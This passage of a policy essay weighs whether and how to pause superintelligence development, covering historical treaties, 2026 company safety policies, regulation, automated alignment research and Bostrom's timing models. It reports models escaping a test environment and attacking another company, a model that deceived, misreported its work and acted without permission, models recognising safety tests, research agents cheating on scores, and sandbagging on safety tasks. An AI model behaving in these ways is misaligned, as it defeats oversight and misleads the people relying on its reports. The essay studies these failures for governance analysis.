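People often spread Covid-19 before they felt ill, and there was no vaccine when it appeared. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments waited until March to act firmly, and WHO estimates that the pandemic led to 14.9 million deaths by the end of 2021. Scientists produced vaccines remarkably quickly, but governments shared them badly. COVAX, an international scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered fewer than half of them. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten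 people in the poorest countries had received a dose. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, but they postponed one of the hardest parts, an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines that result from them.

WHO was central to both efforts, so the contrast between them has more to do with the two diseases, and with how governments treat each other in an emergency, than with WHO. AI is closer to Covid because millions of people can be using a faulty model before anyone notices signs of a problem.

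### How AI compares

| Case | Visible harm | Few actors | Cheap substitute | Checkable compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Yes | Yes | Partly, an ally's protection | Mostly | Warheads down by over four-fifths, danger remains |
| Biological weapons ban | Rarely | No | Partly, other weapons | No | A strong stigma and a vast secret violation |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from 1985 | Few producers | Yes | Yes | Ozone layer recovering |
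| Smallpox eradication | Yes | No | Yes, a vaccine | Yes | Disease eradicated |
| Covid-19 response | Yes, but late | No | Only after a year | Poorly | Fast vaccines, millions dead |
| Advanced AI in 2026 | Limited so far | Yes, for now | For some uses | Partly | Open |

Smallpox shows that success does not require having few actors if the other conditions hold. AI meets none of the conditions fully, and the one it meets best, having few actors, may not last. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects models from around the world, including open ones that anybody can download, to come ever closer to the abilities of today's leading systems.

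These cases give some support to both sides of the dispute about superintelligence. Institutions have a poor record of controlling biological weapons, and engineered pathogens account for much of the background risk in most estimates, so there is reason to doubt that this risk will fall enough on its own. But AI shares most of the features that make biological weapons hard to control, so the same record is a reason to expect governments to cheat on AI agreements.

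### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies began with voluntary promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied commitment to pause.

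Anthropic (2026) said the old thresholds had proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not establish that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on its own. An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

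Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, pointing out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The prospect of an expensive pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow, and they welcome the new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

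The timing of one change looks bad. Once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said its newest model had not reached that level, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. The danger of letting a company write its own standard is that it can remove a threshold its models may soon reach. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and it kept all its existing safeguards. In April it also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports.

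OpenAI did pause some of its work, though only after an accident. In the summer of 2026 its models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a different model it was developing, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and by putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30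 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. It is also evidence that OpenAI's earlier precautions were inadequate, since it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. Anthropic and Meta have had narrow escapes too. Both disclosed that their models had reached real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

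In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

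The safeguards arguably worked. The tests found a fault, safety staff reported it, and the company gave up a product shortly before its developer conference. A critic could reply that everything depended on the company's discretion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, and top management "can approve or reject these recommendations", with a committee of the board overseeing the decision. The sacrifice was also limited, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

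Both readings fit the facts. It would be stronger evidence if a company held back its best model for a long time while a rival pulled ahead. There is also a selection problem, because the public hears when a company shelves a model but may never hear when its managers overrule a warning.

OpenAI's internal organization is harder to judge from outside. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. It is undisputed that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).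 The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reorganization, so the people doing this work evidently still had some influence, though critics may fear that no single team now sees the whole picture and that safety staff have lost independence.

The most recent independent grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. None of the nine companies scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, so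 some companies will see it as hostile, although it relies on a panel of outside experts. The 37 indicators also include governance and transparency, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more without making its models any safer.

By September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Lehane admitted that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory ones. He also endorsed some California bills that OpenAI had previously declined to support. A company that believes competition prevents it from slowing down ought to ask for regulation, and it is encouraging that OpenAI now does, although asking places no burden on the company until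 a legislature writes the rules.

### What governments have done

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. But law alone does not make companies careful, as Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last in the July index. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring.

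The United States had no comparable federal law when Lehane wrote in September 2026. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who could matter a great deal if AI projects are as hard to inspect as Biopreparat was. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for these companies. New York has passed a similar law. But in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation.

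These laws have had some effect. In May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices meet the requirements of California and the EU. California's approach is weak because companies largely write the rules they must follow. If a company decides that a promise to pause is unrealistic and deletes it, the law no longer requires the company to keep it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC did not need a new law to investigate the most powerful AI companies, as defenders of existing institutions can point out, but it is looking for unfair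 or deceptive practices, usually after they have happened. Because a rule against deception punishes companies for breaking promises, it may also encourage them to promise less.

China has required providers of public generative AI services to register and pass security assessments since 2023, and to label AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules are in some respects stricter than anything in the United States. But the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, and a superintelligence would probably exist inside a laboratory before anyone offered it to customers. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims.

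The American and Chinese governments do talk to each other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible and easy to make, but it came with no means of checking it. At talks in July 2026 Chinese officials defended distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Talks about distillation may keep a channel open, but they are a long way from an agreement on safety. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while Trump proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right about China, there is more room for agreement than the American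 rhetoric suggests.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026 over American objections. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules or conduct inspections. Scientific assessments did help governments tighten the Montreal Protocol, but by then the governments had already agreed to act.

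The second *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared the same month. It found that companies had adopted more safety practices but that most were still voluntary. It also described a dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act before the evidence is clear and may act too late if they wait. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests are an example of this dilemma.

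Governments have not been slow to regulate AI by historical standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic bomb, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. But in those three years AI went from a chatbot to a system that could attack another company's computers, whereas CFCs were the same chemicals in 1987 as in 1974.

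### A small test of how fast defenders respond

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before the fixes were in place. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

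SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass attacks. An optimist can say that AI helped defenders find the flaws, and that thousands of strangers then protected much of the internet within days, without a treaty or a regulator. A pessimist can say that the secret leaked, that well-known organizations had to restrict their own services, and that the attackers may simply have been slow.

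Five quiet days are also too few to settle the question. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. PHP's defenders still did well, but conditions were unusually good. The danger was obvious, a small group could write the fix, installing it was free, and every website owner had a selfish reason to install it. The danger of an engineered pathogen would also be obvious, but defenders would have few of the other advantages, because factories need months to make enough vaccine and health workers have to give it to people one at a time.

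## Whether waiting would make humanity readier

Most of the worked examples assumed that waiting lowers transition risk by 10% a year. Waiting lowers the risk only if researchers get better at controlling AI or institutions get better at governing it, so the effect of a real delay would depend on how people used the time.

### How fast safety research is moving

AI systems can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open model and tested them. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and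 a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's findings between attempts and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test they had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to each spend up to eight hours devising a way to reduce one of the faults, covering seven in total. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

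Many plans for superintelligence rely on each generation of AI to help align a stronger successor. Another experiment comes close to that. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

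AI is worse at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs where experienced researchers clearly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way, and most models did not clearly beat chance.

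One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers found the task hard, agreeing with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for strong confidence and a large gap in scores. A long pause could therefore include years of work on badly chosen projects, whoever chooses them.

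### Why these results do not give a value for k

Calculating k from the agents' results requires knowing how much a lower failure rate on a benchmark reduces the probability of existential catastrophe. Halving a small model's deceptive answers might halve the danger from a superintelligence, or it might change nothing because the catastrophe would come from a fault that no benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues chose faults that people can already measure, and they warn that other faults may become dangerous only in more capable models. They did not test whether their improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

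Growing capability can raise transition risk while safety research lowers it, and k is the net effect. The agents made rapid progress because each experiment was short. Harder faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

The 60% from *TASTE* is even less useful for this purpose, since it measures how well a model matched expert opinion at one moment, not how much safer anything became in a year. It also doesn't show that safety research in particular is lagging, because *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar weakness in four other areas of AI and computing. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in those areas. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI-written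 ones down most on their chances of success.

People could also believe they were making progress when they were not. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see what it does, so researchers must judge what indirect evidence implies. If researchers train AI agents to win human approval, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

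Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten safety tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same faults. Tests designed by copies of one model may well miss the same faults.

Some AI systems that do research may also be unreliable. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods that Chen's agents proposed, mostly attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

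Such errors matter because people would decide when to launch based on the progress they believed had been made. In the running example, people who take the impersonal view wait 29 years, expecting transition risk to fall from 20% to 0.9%. If the risk actually fell by only 2% a year, it would still be about 11% when they launched.

None of this shows that k is low. A delay would probably bring quick progress on the faults people can measure and slower, less certain progress on the rest. But developers may fix many of the measurable faults even without a delay, so the case for waiting depends mostly on the faults people can't measure.

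### Pausing before or after the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once there is a finished system to study, then slow down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers could deploy AGI, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause before they launch it. Researchers can study only weaker systems until phase 2, when they can examine the real one, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities in their own work. He assumes that progress in phase 2 would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, close to the phase 1 rate for several years, and very slow after that, as the easier problems run out.

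An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose developers need five years to build the system. During those years, transition risk starts at 20% and falls each year by 10% of its current level. Once the system exists, the risk halves in three months and halves again over the following year. It then falls by 10% a year for five years and by 1% a year after that. Background risk is 0.1% a year.

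| Time of launch | Transition risk | Humanity's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the system exists | 11.8% | 88% |
| As soon as it exists, after building it a year later | 10.6% | 89% |
| One year after it exists | 3.5% | 96% |
| Just over six years after it exists | 1.7% | 97% |

In one example, a year's delay adds one percentage point to the chance of success if it comes before the system exists, and eight points if it comes afterwards. The best pause is then about one year if only people now alive count, and just over six years on the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people. Bostrom, who counts only people now alive, finds that pauses of months or a few years are best in most of his scenarios. His strategy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

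Hurrying through phase 1 is risky because the pause might not happen. The companies most eager to reach phase 2 may be the least willing to pause there. If developers in the example built the system at once and paused for a year, humanity's chance of success would be 94%. If they built it at once and skipped the pause, it would be 80%, lower than the 88% from taking five years and not pausing.

The burst of safety progress is also a guess. Chen's agents offer some support for it, because they improved models by experimenting on them directly, and nobody can experiment on a model that does not exist yet. But a superintelligence might hide its faults better than a small model does. It could also be dangerous while researchers study it, as OpenAI learned on a smaller scale when its models escaped from a test environment.

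For that reason, some people want to stop much earlier, including Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new models. An early pause avoids that danger but gives up any safety progress that requires the finished system. The choice between pausing early and pausing late depends on whether developers could contain the system for a year or more.

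Changes in the death rate would affect the best length of a pause for people now alive. Bostrom thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise the rate than lower it at first, because weapons can spread quickly while new medicines need long trials. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest preserving the brains of people who die during the pause so that later medicine could revive them. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person, but if everyone who died had a 50% chance of being revived, the best pause in Bostrom's basic model would grow from eight months to about seven years.

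### Launching on test results

Fixing a launch date in advance means ignoring whatever people learn in the meantime. Bostrom's most elaborate model therefore uses a policy of launching if test results are good enough and otherwise continuing to work. The decision-maker initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, with an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the risk, and a new test takes place each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time.

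If we ignore the safety progress between tests, one pass lowers the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy launches quickly after repeated passes and waits much longer after repeated failures. But even five passes in a row hardly distinguish a system with a 10% risk, which would pass all five 59% of the time, from one with a 20% risk, which would do so 33% of the time. This is a serious limitation on the impersonal view, where the highest acceptable risk may be below 1%.

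The model also assumes that dangerous systems don't change their behavior when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. Suppose a system with a 95% risk recognized nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those. It would pass about 90% of the time instead of 5%, so passing would be very little evidence that it was safe.

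Testing is useful only if a bad result can stop the launch. Bostrom writes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results, but holding back a finished superintelligence through two years of failures would be harder while investors waited and a rival caught up. Developers could make this easier by publishing their rule for stopping a launch in advance and giving an outside body the power to block one.

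### Whether institutions would use the time

During a delay, institutions could improve, as the ozone treaty did, stagnate, as the ban on biological weapons has, or decay, as nuclear arms control has. Even if they decay, waiting may still be better than hurrying. Suppose that technical research lowers transition risk by 10% a year but worsening institutions raise it by 4% a year. The risk then falls by 6.4% a year, and the best wait on the impersonal view grows from 29 years to about 39, because progress is slower but still outpaces background risk. Institutional decay would have to raise transition risk by nearly 11% a year to make an immediate launch the better choice. Decay that fast could happen, for instance if a stable democracy that leads in AI were turning into a dictatorship.

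The effect of waiting also depends on why institutions are decaying. If AI is damaging them through propaganda, unemployment or concentrated power, halting the growth of AI capabilities would slow the damage, but postponing only the launch of superintelligence would not. Scher and colleagues think world leaders would want at least several years to deal with such problems, even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

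Governments often improve their institutions only after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A successful pause would prevent many AI accidents, which would remove some of the pressure for reform. Without another source of urgency, such as public drills or laws with deadlines, governments might end a ten-year pause with the same institutions they had at the start.

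### Better tools and smarter people

AI tools might help people use the time well. Forecasting tools are the easiest to check, because one that predicts elections, prices and wars builds a track record within months. Two negotiating governments could each tell a shared system the worst terms they would accept, and it would reveal only whether a deal was possible. They would have to trust the system but not each other. Other tools could look for gaps in an official's argument or for evidence against it.

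The same abilities can do harm. A tool that explains a treaty well could also write persuasive propaganda against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI's effect on society's collective reasoning among the great challenges ahead, since AI could improve that reasoning or distort it.

AI may also be better at solving problems than at working out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's latest model as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He thinks it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one critic's impression, but together with *TASTE* it suggests relying on AI tools mainly where someone can check the answer. For example, they could help an inspector compare a country's electricity use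 with its declared data centres, but they would be a poor substitute for human judgement about whether to launch a superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose making people smarter before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom describes this as creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide the world through the transition. They would have human bodies and a human upbringing, so others could probably understand their motives better than a machine's. But they might need thirty years to grow up and master the subject. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, thirty years adds a 3% chance of catastrophe, and at 1% a year it adds 26%. The plan therefore suits the impersonal view, under which the wait is about 29 years, much better than the person-affecting view.

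Intelligence also doesn't guarantee caution, and some people with enhanced intelligence might prefer to build superintelligence themselves. If AI is easier to build than human intelligence is to enhance, as Xiaoguang Li argued in 1999, waiting for such people would require something to hold AI back for decades.

### Three forms of pause

The simplest way to pause is for a leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He notes that leads are now only a few months long. If three months of studying a finished system would halve transition risk, as in the example above, even a lead that short would be very valuable. However, the next developer would have no lead and might launch without the same precautions.

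A government can stop AI development at every company in its territory, and for longer than one company could alone. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The government might also exempt its own military, which would move the work to places with less public scrutiny. Instead of a pause, it could permit any system that met a safety standard, though Bostrom doubts that officials could write the criteria precisely enough.

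An international agreement could restrain rivals directly. A modest version would have the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. Scher and colleagues think that if only these two countries halted, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so a longer halt would need worldwide enforcement.

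| Form of pause | Likely duration | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader spends its lead | Months | Needs no new authority | Ends when a rival catches up |
| National moratorium | About six months before a foreign rival catches up | Binds every company in the country | Military exemptions and foreign rivals |
| International agreement | Years, perhaps decades | Holds rivals back too | Cheating, heavy enforcement and the risk of permanence |

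Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. However, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist but no chief executives.

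### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft puts the United States and China at the head of an executive council, which could later admit other powers. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing AI, and there would be exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

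Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and let inspectors check how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are advanced Nvidia chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take roughly two to four years to reach 10^24 operations, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. The draft also relies on intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers because a large hidden cluster would be much more dangerous.

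Limits on computing power alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills.

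Countries that refused to join would face export controls, and anyone who broke the rules could face sanctions or, if those failed, stronger action to disrupt their project. Under the proposal, the restrictions would end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists.

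The draft may already need revising. It concentrates on training and warns that controls would have to be more invasive once AI could automate much of AI research. Chen's agents already do a narrow form of such research, using a model that the draft would presumably have allowed to stay in use.

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause could come too early, leading people to decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so waiting for certainty could mean stopping too late. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages. This reduces the harm from acting too early but also gives secret projects more time to start.

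During a pause, AI work might move to less careful companies and countries, or into secret military laboratories. Worldwide inspections without a military exemption are the obvious way to prevent this, but they would be the hardest provision for a great power to accept.

A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If chips and methods kept improving during a five-year pause, better methods alone could make the same computing power about 240 times more effective, and society would have had no experience of the systems in between. The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting research and monitoring chips. Broader restrictions make it less likely that progress continues around them, but they also prevent more useful research.

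Enforcing a pause could itself lead to tyranny, since the authorities would be watching data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that an unregulated race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. Their comparison is reasonable if somebody is about to build a controllable superintelligence. But the dangers of enforcement would have much longer to grow over a pause of several decades.

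A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whoever is in charge on the planned launch date may always prefer to wait another year. An expiry date on the pause would force leaders to decide, but a patient cheat would also know how long to wait.

Some of his other worries have less to do with design. A campaign for a pause might polarize politics, provoke the industry into playing down the danger, or produce rules that add compliance work without improving safety. He acknowledges that it could also increase funding for safety research, even if it failed to bring about a pause.

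Bostrom lists many possible failures but gives no probabilities, and a long list does not show that failure is likely. It matters more whether a failed pause achieves nothing or makes things worse. In the running example, a successful ten-year pause raises humanity's chance from 80% to 92%. If a failed pause achieves nothing, the chance is 79%, and the attempt is worthwhile if it has at least about a 6% chance of success. If failure instead means that less careful developers take over and transition risk rises to 30%, humanity's chance falls to 69%, and the attempt needs about a 47% chance of success to be worthwhile.

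### Signs that a pause is working

Nobody could directly observe whether a pause was reducing transition risk, so supporters of a pause would have to decide in advance what evidence to look for. The number of safety papers would be a bad measure, since AI agents can write them with little effort. Correct predictions would be a better measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict a new model's faults from what people knew about earlier models. Researchers could then check those predictions against the new model.

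| Area | The pause is working if | The pause is going to waste if |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Researchers predict faults before new models show them | Benchmark scores rise but new models keep surprising people |
| Testing | Auditors find more of the faults that colleagues hid on purpose | Models recognize most of the tests |
| Checking | Separate teams reach the same result by different methods | Copies of one model write the research and review it |
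| Enforcement | Inspectors find undeclared chips during drills | Unmonitored computing power grows |
| Institutions | Governments pass promised laws and shut systems down faster in practice | Leaders extend the pause without asking what it has achieved |

Researchers could produce some of these signs within a year, but laws and treaties would take longer, so reviewers should set a separate deadline for each. The reviewers should not sell AI or have jobs that depend on the pause. If only the technical work has stalled, leaders can change how they fund it before they consider ending the pause.

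## Who may accept the risk on humanity's behalf

Even if launching superintelligence were a good bet for humanity, because the transition risk was well below the risk it would remove, that would not by itself entitle any particular company or government to launch it. People are entitled to take dangerous jobs or join drug trials because the lives they risk are their own. A launch would endanger more than eight billion people, and none of them could opt out. A company answers mainly to its shareholders, and even the American government represents only about 4% of the world's population.

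### The argument from consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse, but the driver does at least ask them. Häggström writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked few or none of the people whose lives his company may be risking. He accepts that advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. But the possible loss is also vastly greater, and nobody knows the probability, so he thinks Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

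The Manhattan Project is a precedent for risking everyone's lives without asking them. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, and the project went ahead, though they wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". They were right, but that does not show they were entitled to decide for everyone.

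In medicine, informed consent means that each patient understands the risks and can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can apply to projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop, but without a veto some people would bear a risk they had not agreed to. He therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He does not require unanimity because that would amount to a complete ban.

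He does not say how large a solid majority is. If it were 60%, more than three billion people could face the risk against their will. People usually tolerate losing a vote partly because they can win the next one, but a failed launch might leave nobody to hold another, which is a reason to set the threshold high. Someone would also have to speak for children, who are nearly a third of humanity.

People would need to know how much risk they were agreeing to in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. He gives a version of the survival argument as his reason: AI might save humanity from other threats. But if developers treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 50% after 35 releases.

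### Risks that nobody agreed to

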